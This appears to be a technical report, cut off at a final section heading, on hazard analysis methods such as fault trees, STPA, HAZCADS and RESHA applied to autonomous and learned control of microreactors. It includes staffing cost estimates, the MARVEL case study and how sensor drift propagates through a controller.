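# Hazard analyses of autonomous control for microreactors and advanced reactors

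## Why run a small reactor with few or no operators on site?

A microreactor is a very small nuclear reactor, usually one built in a factory and transportable by truck or train. Engineers generally put the upper limit at 20 megawatts, but some measure electricity and others measure heat. *Concepts for Autonomous Operation of Microreactors* (Ramuhalli and Cetiner, 2019), a report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, gives a range of 1 to 20 megawatts of electricity. *Assessment of Technoeconomic Opportunities in Automation for Nuclear Microreactors* (Naranjo de Candido, Al Rashdan and colleagues, 2024), a study from MIT and Idaho National Laboratory, sets the limit at 20 megawatts of heat, which would produce perhaps a third as many megawatts of electricity. A conventional large reactor produces around 1,000 megawatts of electricity. The likely customers for microreactors are mines, military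 bases and isolated towns, most of which now burn diesel.

Many developers plan to run these reactors with few or no people on site and to have software do much of the operating. US national laboratories and universities have used hazard analysis, a systematic search for what could go wrong, to study this plan for microreactors and some larger advanced reactors. Advanced reactors are newer designs that often use gas, sodium, molten salt or heat pipes instead of ordinary water to carry heat away. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss if the surrounding conditions are bad enough.

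In late 2026, US microreactors are at the testing stage. The California company Antares started a chain reaction in its Mark-0 microreactor in June, at essentially no power (Patel, *Antares Mark-0 Becomes First Advanced Nuclear Reactor to Achieve Criticality*, 2026). By early July, a fourth advanced reactor had started a chain reaction (Department of Energy, 2026). Antares aims to produce electricity in 2027 (Antares, 2026) with a successor, the Mark-1, which the department was still reviewing in October (Patel, *Antares Secures BWXT Fuel Agreement, Advances DOE Review for Electricity-Producing Mark-1*, 2026).

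### How a small reactor makes and sheds heat

Inside the core, neutrons split uranium nuclei. Each split releases heat and two or three more neutrons, some of which split further nuclei. Engineers track this chain reaction with a multiplication factor, k, which is the number of splits in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. When k = 1, the reaction just sustains itself and the reactor is "critical", which is the normal condition of a running reactor. Power rises when k is above 1 and falls when it is below 1. Reactivity, ρ = (k − 1)/k, measures how far the reactor is from critical. Useful values are tiny, so engineers count them in units of one hundred-thousandth, or pcm.

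An operator or a controller changes the power by moving material that absorbs neutrons. Control rods slide into the core to lower k and out to raise it. Some microreactor designs use control drums, which are cylinders around the edge of the core with an absorber on one side. Turning the absorber towards the core lowers k, and turning it away raises k.

Temperature also acts on the reaction. As the fuel heats up, the uranium captures more neutrons without splitting (physicists call this Doppler broadening), and the core expands and lets more neutrons escape. Both effects lower the reactivity. A simple version of the relation is

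ρ = ρ_c + α(T − T₀)

where ρ_c is the reactivity that the rods or drums add, T is the core temperature, T₀ is the temperature at which the reactor last sat in balance, and α is a negative number. Suppose, for illustration, that α is −2 pcm per degree Celsius and a controller pulls out a rod worth 100 pcm. The power rises and the core warms. At 50 degrees above the starting point the feedback has cancelled the 100 pcm, and the reactor settles at a hotter balance instead of running away. The effect works in the other direction too. When a turbine draws more heat, the core cools a little, the reactivity rises, and the power climbs to meet the demand.

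Ramuhalli and Cetiner describe many microreactor concepts as slow to change and largely self-controlling for this reason. They expect that an autonomous controller would mainly keep the plant from drifting into states that could affect safety if left uncorrected.

In some designs, a coolant such as helium or molten salt carries heat from the core to a turbine or an industrial process. Others use heat pipes, which are sealed tubes in which a liquid metal boils at the hot end and condenses at the cold end, with no pump. The core still needs cooling after the chain reaction stops, because radioactive fragments in the fuel keep decaying. They give off roughly 6 percent of full power at shutdown, and less as time passes. A small core has less of this heat to lose and more surface for its volume, which is largely why designers think it can cool on its own.

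### Plant control, protection and passive safety

Three layers act on the reactor. Ordinary plant control runs it from day to day by moving rods or drums, adjusting flows, and matching output to demand. The reactor protection system has its own sensors and triggers a scram, a rapid shutdown, when a measured quantity such as temperature or neutron flux crosses a set limit, regardless of what the plant control system is doing. Passive safety relies on physical effects that need no power or commands, such as gravity pulling a rod into the core or heat escaping through the vessel wall.

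Designers and regulators also sort equipment by how much the safety case depends on it. A safety case is the developer's argument that the reactor will not release dangerous amounts of radioactivity. The protection system is safety equipment and has to meet strict standards of reliability and independence. A non-safety system is one the safety case does not depend on to prevent or limit a release. Ramuhalli and Cetiner classify autonomous control as non-safety. So do Naranjo de Candido and colleagues, whose design has a protection system that is not connected to any outside network and can shut the reactor down and start heat removal without a human or the autonomous controller.

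This arrangement appeals to developers because they can improve the control software without having to justify the protection system again. But "non-safety" means only that the safety case does not rely on the controller, which can still do damage. Naranjo de Candido and colleagues point out that frequent power swings could fatigue components, which they treat as a nuclear safety concern.

### Automatic, autonomous, remote and learned control

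People often use these four words loosely, and a reactor can combine several of them.

Automatic control follows a rule to reach a target that someone has set. Large nuclear plants already have feedback systems that track a set point so that generation matches demand, and a person steps in when conditions become abnormal. Autonomous control also selects the target, across several operating modes such as start-up, hot standby and full power. For example, in Oak Ridge's plan for the Transformational Challenge Reactor, a demonstration project, software would take the reactor from hot standby to full power and then follow a changing power profile by choosing a group of rods and inserting, withdrawing or stopping it.

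Remote operation means that the people overseeing a reactor work away from its site. In the scheme of Naranjo de Candido and colleagues, a person in a distant centre monitors data from many reactors and can send each one only a shutdown command. That person cannot adjust the power, and someone has to travel to the site to restart a reactor.

A learned controller gets its behaviour from training on data or simulation. *Multistep Criticality Search and Power Shaping in Microreactors with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes one for a simulated heat-pipe microreactor inspired by Westinghouse's eVinci design. The controller was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives a score for each. The researchers ran a detailed physics simulation to get data on drum positions, criticality and the spread of power. They used those data to build a faster approximate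 model, then trained the controller on that model. After about an hour of training, the better of two learning methods found drum positions that kept the reactor within 10 pcm of critical and the power even across the core's six sectors, with a tilt ratio of about 1.002 against a limit of 1.02. Each decision took around 0.025 seconds. The controller found good positions for given reactor states, but the researchers left temperature control and live changes in demand to future work.

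The Oak Ridge start-up software, by contrast, needs no training because engineers write out its states and permitted moves by hand. Control software can be autonomous without using machine learning, and autonomy and machine learning bring different hazards.

How much a controller decides is a matter of degree. The engineer Thomas Sheridan proposed a scale of ten levels for machines in general, from full human control to full computer control. Ramuhalli and Cetiner adapt his continuum to reactors and give four example degrees:

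- Fully manual operation. Every sensor reading goes to a person, who decides and acts.
- Automated procedures. The controller makes limited decisions, and a person selects each change of operating mode.
- Decisions within one mode. The controller manages the reactor inside a single operating mode, and the protection system overrides it if a reading crosses a trip limit.
- Risk-informed decisions. The controller also makes some of the changes between modes. In its more useful form it works from forecasts of demand and of the condition of the equipment.

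Ramuhalli and Cetiner warn that as control becomes more autonomous, the likelihood and possible consequences of machine error grow, while the chance for a person to intervene can shrink. They therefore treat the degree of autonomy as a trade-off in which the designer weighs fewer staff against more complexity.

*Opportunities and Challenges for Remote Microreactor Operations* (Stevens, Oncken and colleagues, 2023), from Idaho National Laboratory and Oregon State University, gives a more detailed scale, from level 0, with no automation, to level 5. At level 4, the automated system runs the reactor and provides its own fallback in a fairly wide range of conditions, but a supervisor who knows the system must still be on site. A reactor with nobody on site is at level 5, the only level where the supervisor works elsewhere. Stevens and colleagues advise starting at a lower level because no one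 had yet operated a power reactor remotely.

### The digital twin

Several of these schemes depend on a digital twin, a computer model that takes in live data from the plant. Stevens and colleagues trace the idea to Michael Grieves, who introduced it in a University of Michigan course in 2003. Grieves named three parts: a physical product, a virtual product, and the connections that carry information between them. The live connection distinguishes a twin from an ordinary simulator, which can show how a reactor of a certain design behaves. A twin is meant to follow one particular reactor, including conditions such as a worn pump or a drifting thermometer.

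In a reactor, the twin could estimate the present state, including quantities that no sensor measures directly, and predict what a command would do before anyone sends it. For example, if a controller proposes to raise the power by 10 percent, the twin can simulate the change and show whether any temperature would pass its limit. Its accuracy is limited by the model and the readings it uses. Stevens and colleagues note that "digital twin" has no universal definition, so two studies that both use the term may have built quite different things.

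### What the staff cost

The main reason to run a microreactor with few or no operators on site is to save money. Conventional US plants employ 500 to 1,000 people each, according to Naranjo de Candido and colleagues, and spread their wages over a large output. A microreactor produces too little electricity to do that. Staffing one post around the clock takes about five full-time workers, allowing for shifts, training and leave. The same researchers say that to compete, a microreactor should need fewer than 1.5 workers per megawatt of electricity, including maintenance and security staff. For a 2-megawatt reactor, that means fewer than three workers, too few to staff even one post around the clock.

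The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Nuclear Costs in Context* (2025) reports that the US industry spent nearly $10.5 billion on labour in 2023 and $5.44 billion on capital, or $7.06 per megawatt-hour. The capital figures imply an output of about 770 million megawatt-hours, so labour cost the industry roughly $13.60 per megawatt-hour, nearly twice its capital spending.

Naranjo de Candido and colleagues use 6 megawatts of heat as representative of a microreactor. Such a reactor delivers 2 megawatts of electricity if it converts a third of its heat, and about 15,800 megawatt-hours a year if it runs 90 percent of the time. Their reference case has twelve people on site at $178,500 each, which comes to $2.14 million a year, or about $136 per megawatt-hour. That is ten times the figure for the large plants. The true gap is wider, because the large plants' figure covers all labour, while the twelve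 people do not include repair crews, engineers or managers.

The table shows the four staffing models from Naranjo de Candido and colleagues. The last column applies the same assumed output to their yearly totals.

| Staffing model | Workers per reactor | Staff cost per year | Staff plus added equipment, per year | Cost per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First units, with armed guards | 22 on site | $3.93 million | $3.93 million | $249 |
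| Reference case, no guards | 12 on site | $2.14 million | $2.14 million | $136 |
| Sensors replace routine checks | 5 on site | $0.89 million | $1.05 million | $67 |
| Autonomous control and remote monitoring | 0.1 off site | $0.02 million | $0.38 million | $24 |

Staff cost per megawatt-hour depends heavily on the reactor's size. At 20 megawatts of heat, the same twelve people would cost about $41 per megawatt-hour, still a third of the roughly $120 that Idaho National Laboratory (2024) projected as the full cost of electricity from a mass-produced microreactor. For MARVEL, the laboratory's test microreactor, Abou Jaoude (2025) lists an estimated yearly operating and maintenance cost of about $3.9 million, all of it for staff.

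Well over half of the saving between the reference case and the last row comes from sensors that transmit their readings automatically, before any autonomous control is added. The model assumes that a worker spends a total of two minutes per shift reading each of 250 sensors, which adds up to more than eight hours, or one person's whole shift. Automatic readings remove this work while the operators stay in place.

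Besides cost, one motive is that qualified staff are hard to find for a site such as an Arctic mine. Stevens and colleagues add that with a remote centre, the owner would not need a complete control room at every site. Changing demand is another reason. A large plant mostly runs at steady power, but a microreactor may have to follow a small local grid or switch between electricity and industrial heat. Ramuhalli and Cetiner argue that a small crew would struggle to decide on these changes in time. They also expect the frequent changes to wear equipment and cause more upsets, which the automation would have to handle.

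The estimate in the last row of the table is less well supported than the others. The researchers judged that each reactor would need remote attention 24 times a year, for four hours each time. Those 96 hours are about a twentieth of one person's working year, so they assigned one monitor to every 20 reactors. But staffing a monitoring room around the clock takes five workers, so that ratio is achieved only when about 100 reactors share the room. With five reactors, the monitoring alone would cost each of them $178,500 a year, or about $11 per megawatt-hour, which is still far cheaper than twelve people on site. With one reactor, remote monitoring would save nothing on operators compared with the five-person model.

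Naranjo de Candido and colleagues also conclude that developers should automate routine work first, because upsets, shutdowns and restarts take up less than 1 percent of staff time. This seems right for wage costs, but they acknowledge that their cost model leaves out risk. It values an hour of deciding whether to shut down a malfunctioning reactor the same as an hour of reading gauges.

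## How do analysts look for hazards in an automated reactor?

Analysts study digital and autonomous reactor control with two basic methods, fault trees and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), and two hybrids of them, HAZCADS and RESHA. The methods differ most in how they treat a controller that causes harm while working as its designers intended.

### Fault trees

Bell Laboratories developed fault tree analysis in 1961 for the US Air Force, to find which combinations of failures could launch a Minuteman missile by accident. The analyst writes an unwanted event at the top and works down through its causes, joining them with AND if all of them must occur or with OR if any one is enough.

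*Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (Thomas, 2012) reproduces an early Bell example about a hot-water tank. The tank ruptures if its relief valve fails to lift and the gas stays on. The gas stays on if the temperature device fails to trigger the controller, the controller fails to operate the gas valve, or the gas valve fails to close.

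A cut set is a combination of failures that is enough to cause the top event. This tree has three minimal cut sets, each pairing the relief valve with one of the other failures, so the relief valve deserves the most attention. If the failures are independent and each has, say, a 1 percent chance of occurring, the chance of a rupture is about

0.01 × (0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 0.0003

or 3 in 10,000. Fault trees suit pumps, valves and relays, for which engineers can estimate failure rates, and the nuclear industry uses them heavily.

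Thomas objects that the method gives analysts little help in finding causes. They have to think of the causes themselves, and the tree only records them. In one of his examples, the tree for an aircraft collision-avoidance system omits the case where an alert appears and the air traffic controller does not notice it.

Software is a deeper problem because it does not wear out and can be unsafe while correctly following flawed instructions. Thomas notes that analysts often leave software out of the tree or draw one box labelled "software failure" without analysing it further. In a reactor that runs itself, most of the new hazards would come from the software.

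### STPA

Leveson and Thomas (2018), in the *STPA Handbook*, treat an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even when no component has failed. They give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose leg sensors were supposed to detect the landing so that the software could switch off the descent engines. Unfolding the legs also produced false signals. Engineers expected this noise, but nobody had put it into the software requirements. The software registered the noise as a landing and switched off the engines 40 metres above the surface.

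Williams and Clark (2019), in *Using Systems Theoretic Perspectives for Risk-Informed Cyber Hazard Analysis in Nuclear Power*, describe a similar hypothetical case for a reactor. A controller shuts the reactor down whenever the pressure passes a threshold. The operators expect the pressure to pass it during start-up and consider this acceptable, but the controller shuts the reactor down anyway. The plant cannot start, even though the sensor, the controller and the operators have all performed as intended.

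STPA looks for such cases in four steps:

1. List the losses to prevent, and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what sends commands to what, and what information comes back.
3. Take each command and ask how it could be unsafe.
4. Work out what could cause each unsafe command, or cause the equipment not to carry out a safe one.

Leveson and Thomas treat a hazard as a state of the whole system. For example, an aircraft being too close to other objects on the ground is a hazard, and brake failure, a wet runway and a software error are possible causes. Analysts invert the hazard to get a safety constraint, in this case that the aircraft must keep a minimum distance from other objects.

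### Worked example: turning the drums

This example uses a hypothetical microreactor and invented numbers. An automatic controller turns the reactor's control drums to hold the core at a target temperature.

**Losses.** People are exposed to radioactivity (L-1), the reactor suffers damage (L-2), or the site loses its electricity (L-3).

The first hazard (H-1) is a core hotter than 725°C, the most its materials can withstand, which leads to L-1 or L-2. The second (H-2) is the reactor producing less heat than the site needs, which leads to L-3. A jammed drum is not listed as a hazard because it is a possible cause of either one.

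In the control loop, the controller sends a command to the drum motors, which turn the drums. This changes the reactivity and so the core temperature. A thermometer in the coolant outlet sends a reading back to the controller. The controller has a process model, which here is its current estimate of the core temperature and drum positions, and a rule for choosing the next command. The reactor protection system forms a separate loop that can scram the reactor.

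**Unsafe control actions.** The table takes one command, "turn the absorbers away from the core", which raises the power.

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The controller leaves the drums where they are when the site needs more heat | H-2 |
| Given when it should not be | The controller turns the absorbers away after a coolant pump has stopped | H-1 |
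| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The controller turns the absorbers away before a starting pump has reached full speed | H-1 |
| Lasts too long or stops too soon | The controller keeps turning the absorbers away after the core has reached its target | H-1 |

**Causal scenario.** In the last row, the controller is raising the core from 650 to 700°C. The thermometer is accurate, but hot coolant takes time to reach it, so its reading is 30 seconds old. The drums add 2 pcm of reactivity per second. If the core's feedback is −2 pcm per degree and we ignore the short delay while the fuel warms, the core heats by 1 degree per second. By the time the reading reaches 700°C and the controller stops the drums, the core is at 730°C, 5 degrees over the limit.

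No component has failed. The feedback has prevented a runaway, but the position of the drums determines the temperature at which the core settles, and that temperature is too high. If the protection system's thermometer is in the same pipe, its scram will also come 30 seconds late.

The target is 25 degrees below the limit and the reading is 30 seconds old, so the core must not warm faster than 25/30, or 0.83, degrees per second. The drums must therefore add no more than about 1.67 pcm of reactivity per second. Instead of limiting the drums this way, the designer could install a faster thermometer or lower the target.

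A fault tree that listed only broken parts would miss this scenario. But STPA does not show whether a late reading is more likely than a jammed drum, or which the designer should fix first.

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that older methods found, and more, and took less time and money. They advocate the method, and the comparisons they cite are presentations at STPA workshops held at MIT, so this is weaker evidence than an independent trial. The US regulator has also looked into STPA, with Thomas, in *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (2021).

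### HAZCADS: putting unsafe commands into a fault tree

Sandia National Laboratories developed HAZCADS (Hazard and Consequence Analysis for Digital Systems) in research sponsored by the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry body. The analyst uses the early steps of STPA to find unsafe control actions, adds them to an ordinary fault tree alongside the hardware failures, and solves the tree for its cut sets. The cut sets show which unsafe control actions could cause a serious event alone and which could do so only in combination with other events.

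Williams and Clark tried this on an imaginary but realistic feedwater system, which supplies water to two steam generators that draw heat from a large reactor. The top event was the loss of both generators. An ordinary fault tree gave 36 cut sets, and the combined tree gave 256:

- 36 contained only hardware failures, the same ones as before.
- 120 combined hardware failures with unsafe control actions.
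- 100 contained only unsafe control actions.

In 100 of the combinations, the plant could lose its feedwater without any hardware failure. The analysis also narrowed the search, because 8 of the system's 18 digital components appeared in no cut set.

Williams and Clark assign no probabilities to the cut sets, and some may be extremely unlikely, so the sevenfold increase does not mean that the risk is seven times higher. They also enter each unsafe control action in the tree as an undeveloped event, whose causes someone still has to work out. In the drum example, HAZCADS would show whether turning the drums for too long could damage the core by itself or only if the protection system also failed, but the analyst would still have to discover that the cause was a late thermometer reading.

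### RESHA: copies that fail together

A reactor protection system usually has several channels, called divisions, that do the same job, so that one can fail without disabling the system. If all the divisions run the same software, a single mistake in it can make them fail together, which engineers call a common cause failure.

Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2020), in *A Redundancy-Guided Approach for the Hazard Analysis of Digital Instrumentation and Control*, argue that ordinary STPA can overlook it. Analysts normally draw one box for a function, however many copies of the equipment perform it, and consider the copies only in the final step. Shorthill and colleagues, at Idaho National Laboratory and the University of Pittsburgh, developed RESHA (Redundancy-guided Systems-theoretic Hazard Analysis) to bring the copies in from the start. It has seven steps:

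1. Collect the design and sketch the system, including every redundant part.
2. Build a fault tree of the hardware failures.
3. Draw the control structure in layers, from divisions down to the units and modules inside them, and find the unsafe control actions.
4. Add the relevant unsafe control actions to the tree as software failures.
5. Add common cause failures for each group of identical parts.
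6. Solve the tree and look for the smallest cut sets, above all any single failure that disables the whole system.
7. Trace the causes of the most serious failures and find ways to remove them.

*An Integrated Risk Assessment Process of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2021) estimates failure probabilities for a digital system with four divisions that scrams a large reactor. The estimated probability that the software of one signal processor fails on its own is 1.55 × 10⁻⁴, or about 1 in 6,400. If the divisions were independent, the probability of one such failure in each of the four would be that number to the fourth power, about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶. The paper's estimate for a common cause failure across all divisions is 8.5 × 10⁻⁶, more than ten billion times higher.

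Even so, software contributed little to the estimated failure probability of the whole digital system, which was 1.27 × 10⁻⁶, compared with 4.29 × 10⁻⁶ for an older two-channel analogue system. Mechanically sticking control rods contributed most, and Zhang and colleagues credit the highly redundant design for the small effect of the software. The software figures are rough because little test data was available. Zhang and colleagues assumed that software failures come from human errors during development, and used estimates of how often people make such errors.

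RESHA is designed for redundant systems, so it suits a microreactor's protection system better than it suits a single computer that handles ordinary control. It would be relevant to learned controllers if a developer installed several copies as backups, because copies trained on the same data would have the same gaps, and a vote among them would not reveal the error.

Idaho has since extended the method to systems that send information instead of commands. *LWRS Efforts on Qualitative and Quantitative Risk Assessment of Digital Software Systems* (Chen, Bao and Shorthill, 2024) adds "unsafe information flows", meaning feedback that is missing, unwanted, badly timed, or wrong in value. In its example, a defect in the software of a car's laser sensor gives a false range in the rain, and the automatic emergency brake engages although the road is clear. Repairing the brake controller would not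 help, because the fault is in the information it receives. Unsafe information flows are also a useful category for analyzing a digital twin, which may never move a drum itself but can give a bad estimate to the controller that does.

### The MARVEL project

The most detailed application of STPA to a microreactor found for this report is in Idaho National Laboratory's *FY25 Security Inclusive Model-Based Systems Engineering Project* (Eggers, Sinha Roy and colleagues, 2025), which analyzes the laboratory's MARVEL reactor. A sodium-potassium alloy carries heat out of MARVEL's core by natural circulation, and four Stirling engines, which are piston engines driven by outside heat, turn that heat into electricity.

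The project combined STPA with cyber-informed engineering, in which designers supplement ordinary computer security by changing the physical plant so that a digital fault or attack can do less damage. Eggers and colleagues wanted to do this inside the reactor's design model, a linked set of requirements, diagrams and simulations, so they could test each change before anyone built it.

The analysts limited their study to the control unit of the Stirling engines and one of its commands, "Engine STOP". They found six unsafe control actions for that command.

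| "Engine STOP" is ... | Hazard | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when an engine's cooling water falls below 20 litres per minute | The engine runs without enough cooling | Engine damage |
| Given too late after the water falls below that flow | The engine runs without enough cooling | Engine damage |
| Not given after the reactor shuts down | The engines overcool the reactor's coolant boundary | Cracked or deformed parts, possibly a release of radioactivity |
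| Given too late after the reactor shuts down | The engines overcool the reactor's coolant boundary | Cracked or deformed parts, possibly a release of radioactivity |
| Given while the reactor is at power | Heat stays in the reactor | Rising temperature and a scram |
| Given before the reactor has come down to a specified power | Heat stays in the reactor | Rising temperature and a scram |

Overcooling is easy to overlook because people usually worry about a reactor losing its cooling. After a shutdown the core produces much less heat, but the engines keep removing heat until they become too cool to run. The metal around the coolant can then cool so fast that it cracks.

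Eggers and colleagues worked out 45 causal scenarios for three of the six unsafe control actions. Some begin with a failed part or a corrupted message, and others begin when someone miscalibrates a sensor or leaves a control panel in the wrong setting. One scenario resembles the drum example. The control unit automatically stops an engine when its water flow reads below 20 litres per minute. If the reading is falsely low, the unit works as designed but stops a healthy engine. Heat then builds up in the reactor, the protection system scrams it, and the plant loses output.

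Eggers and colleagues point out that the scram is the correct response, although an owner who depends on the electricity may still consider it a serious loss. The loss would be greater at an unattended site because, under the scheme of Naranjo de Candido and colleagues, someone has to travel there to restart the reactor.

The project ended with proposed changes, which MARVEL's designers could turn into formal requirements:

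- Test throughout development that low water flow stops the engine, and that a reactor shutdown does too.
- Add a second, analogue flow switch wired directly to the engine, so that it works even if the control unit fails. Its limit should be lower than the control unit's, to keep the two from conflicting.
- Add a separate circuit that lets a person stop the engines by hand.
- Add an intermediate cooling system that can isolate the reactor's coolant from the engines.
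- Have operators inspect the equipment on regular rounds, and monitor its condition.
- Lock the control cabinets and panels, control access to the maintenance laptop, and divide the network into protected zones.

The manual circuit and the inspection rounds depend on people. Eggers and colleagues acknowledge that the circuit would work only if the operator followed the procedure. A developer who wanted to run a similar reactor with nobody on site would have to replace the rounds.

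MARVEL's designers have already made one such change. In 2025 they designed an intermediate cooling loop and moved the engines out of the reactor pit, partly because of the overcooling hazard and partly because the engines were less reliable when mounted on top of the reactor. The other proposals remain untested. The project's first modelling tool could not connect to the simulation software, so Eggers and colleagues started over with a different one. Their new model treats the reactor as a simple source of heat, which is too coarse to show how the reactor's structure would respond to overcooling.

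The analysis covered only limited automatic control and no learned controller. The engine control unit adjusts pumps and a fan and can stop an engine by itself, but operators start the engines and raise the reactor's power from a control room in another building. The analysis excluded the control drums, the central rod, the main reactor control system and remote operation, which Eggers and colleagues plan to cover later.

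### Has anyone fully analysed a learned reactor controller?

In the last step of STPA, analysts look for reasons a controller would give an unsafe command. If the software is hand-written, an engineer can read the rule that produced the command, but in a neural network the rule is spread across many numerical weights, and nobody can read it directly.

In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) replace much of that reading with experiments. They demonstrate their method on a simulated delivery drone trained by reinforcement learning for 20 million steps. They divide its flight into take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing, and test the trained controller on each separately. The method then calls for adding disturbances, such as noisy or delayed sensor readings, slow motors and wind of up to 40 miles per hour, to find the conditions that lead to unsafe actions. Developers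 use the results to change the training and then test again. Senczyszyn and colleagues say that this cannot guarantee safety, because the tests cover only the disturbances that someone chose to try.

Training is another source of hazards. In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) reviewed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned parts. Only two included the development process in the control structure. The rest covered only the system in operation, where an analyst can see a bad decision but may not be able to trace it to missing training data. The systems were mostly cars, ships and robots, and none was a reactor. STPA can be applied to learned controllers, as in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), which analyzes a neural-network controller paired with a safety monitor.

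Five searches of research papers and the web found no published US study that does a full hazard analysis of a particular learned controller for a reactor. Such an analysis would identify losses and hazards, then the controller's unsafe control actions, their causes, and the resulting requirements. The searches did not separately cover reinforcement-learning papers from 2024 to 2026, so such a study may exist.

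At least six US works discuss requirements, designs or risks for autonomous or remote reactors without going that far. Two are the reports by Ramuhalli and Cetiner and by Stevens and colleagues. *Transformational Challenge Reactor Autonomous Control System Framework and Key Enabling Technologies* (Cetiner and Ramuhalli, 2019) sets out a design framework. *Uncertainty quantification and software risk analysis for digital twins* (Lin, Bao and Dinh, 2021) reviews ways to assess a digital twin's software. *Cyber Attack and Defense Use Cases for Autonomous and Remote Operations* (Spirito, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) and *Cyber Risk Assessment of Traditional and Automated Machine Learning in Autonomous Control* (Yockey, 2023) deal with security.

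Two more studies examine a single hazard in a working model. Both concern the Nearly Autonomous Management and Control system (NAMAC), a research system whose neural-network digital twins diagnose the state of a simulated reactor. *Data Coverage Assessment on Neural Network Based Digital Twins for Autonomous Control* (Wang, Lin and Dinh) examines what happens when a twin receives data unlike its training data. *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control* (Shorthill, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests a filter that rejects a twin's fuel-temperature predictions when too little training data supports them.

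The filter study comes closest to a full analysis, because it examines a specific learned model and a specific way it can fail. But it evaluates the twin's predictions one at a time and does not trace which commands a wrong prediction could lead to, or what those commands would do to the reactor. Zhang and colleagues noted in 2021 that others had suggested using Idaho's whole risk process, including RESHA, on NAMAC's twins. The searches found no published analysis that does this.

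## What happens when sensors degrade or mislead the controller?

In the drum example, the core overheated even though the thermometer was accurate, because the reading arrived 30 seconds late. Sensors can also drift, stick at one value or fail, and an intruder can falsify their data. Operators at a staffed plant who doubt a reading can check other instruments or send a colleague to look. At an unattended site, the software has to detect the fault from the data it receives, and some faults leave few signs in that data.

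### How one bad reading spreads

Ramuhalli and Cetiner divide autonomous operation into five steps: observe, quantify the state, anticipate, decide and actuate. An error in the first step can pass through all the others. Suppose the thermometer in the hypothetical microreactor drifts down by 2°C a month. After one month, it reads 698°C when the core is at its target of 700°C.

1. Observe. The controller receives a reading of 698°C.
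2. Quantify the state. The software combines this with its other data and estimates that the core is 2 degrees too cool.
3. Anticipate. It compares the estimated state with present and forecast demand, and calculates that the core will deliver slightly too little heat.
4. Decide. It looks for a state that is safe, reachable in time and able to meet the demand. A slightly hotter core passes all three tests, because the software works out the safety margin from the same wrong temperature.
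5. Actuate. The motors turn the drums, the core warms to 702°C, and the thermometer reads 700°C.

If this continues, the core passes its 725°C limit after about a year and reaches 740°C after 20 months. The reading stays close to 700°C throughout, so an alarm on it would never sound. An engineer might notice that the drums have by then added 80 pcm too much reactivity, but could mistake the extra movement for ordinary fuel consumption, because the drums also have to turn outwards as the reactor uses up its fuel. The reactor protection system should still scram the reactor, but if its thermometers are the same model and have been exposed to the same heat for the same 20 months, they may have drifted too.

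Ramuhalli and Cetiner consider it virtually impossible to have full information about a reactor's state, so they want decisions that remain sound when some of it is missing or wrong. One way is to carry the uncertainty through every step. If the controller worked with "700°C, give or take 30" instead of "700°C", it would have to aim for 695°C or less to stay under the limit. That protects the core until the drift exceeds 30 degrees, but it runs the core cooler than necessary when the thermometer is accurate.

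### Oak Ridge's eleven requirements

Ramuhalli and Cetiner list eleven high-level requirements for a fully autonomous controller:

- It is a non-safety system and cannot interfere with safety equipment.
- It fits the plan for operating the reactor, which divides the work between people and software.
- It accepts operators' commands and ranks them alongside its own decisions.
- It can make decisions in several operating modes.
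- It responds quickly enough for the reactor it controls.
- It stays reliable over the long term, so that ageing equipment, including sensors, has little effect on safety or operation.
- It is deterministic: the same inputs always produce the same output.
- Its decisions are robust to uncertain measurements.
- Engineers can test it thoroughly, and the tests confirm that it blocks unexpected moves that would break the safety rules.
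- It records the reason for each decision.
- Its communications are secure against tampering.

In discussing robustness, they name sensor drift, degradation and failure as sources of uncertainty, but give more weight to having too few sensors to capture the quantity of interest. For example, a hot spot can develop in a core between thermometers that are all accurate.

Suggested measures for long-term reliability include redundant equipment and ways to measure and correct degradation. Two thermometers that disagree reveal a fault, but not which one is wrong. A third allows a majority vote, though three of the same model could drift together, much as identical software can fail together in every division of a protection system. Voting is riskier when sensors are sparse, because a real hot spot may affect only one thermometer and the vote would then discard the only correct warning.

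### Can a network with memory be deterministic?

Ramuhalli and Cetiner define determinism strictly: the internal state or memory of the decision algorithm should not affect its output. A recurrent neural network, which engineers often use for data that change over time, appears to break this rule. At each moment t it combines the new readings, x, with a memory, h, of earlier ones to produce an output, y:

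hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

yₜ = g(hₜ)

At the same reading of 690°C, such a network might raise the power if the core has been cooling but leave it unchanged if the core has been warming.

This is often what an engineer wants, and much simpler controllers behave the same way. Many industrial controllers add up past errors to remove a steady offset, and the running total is a form of memory. The start-up supervisor that Oak Ridge planned also responds to an event according to its current state. Taken literally, the requirement would exclude both. It would be more workable to require that the same readings and the same stored state always produce the same output. A recurrent network with fixed weights can meet that requirement, but it is harder to test because engineers have to cover combinations of readings and stored states, not just readings.

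Designers can also avoid carrying memory over by giving the network a fixed window of recent readings and clearing its memory before each window, so that its output depends only on those readings. In *Graph Neural ODE Digital Twins for Control-Oriented Reactor Thermal-Hydraulic Forecasting*, Almukhametov, Lim and colleagues (2026) supply each measured temperature together with its rate of change, calculated from a short history. Their model can then distinguish heating from cooling without recurrent memory. *Towards Efficient Parametric State Estimation in Circulating Fuel Reactors* (2025) keeps the memory, using a recurrent network to estimate the state of a molten-salt reactor, including from sensors outside the core.

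A network that engineers update in service is a harder case because training changes its weights, so the same readings and memory can produce different outputs at different times. A network that learns continuously therefore fails even the looser version of the requirement. If engineers freeze the weights between updates, each version can be deterministic, but they have to test every new version and record which version made each decision. A bad sensor's readings can also enter the training data, and the new version may then make wrong predictions even after the sensor is replaced.

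### Hot cores with little room for instruments

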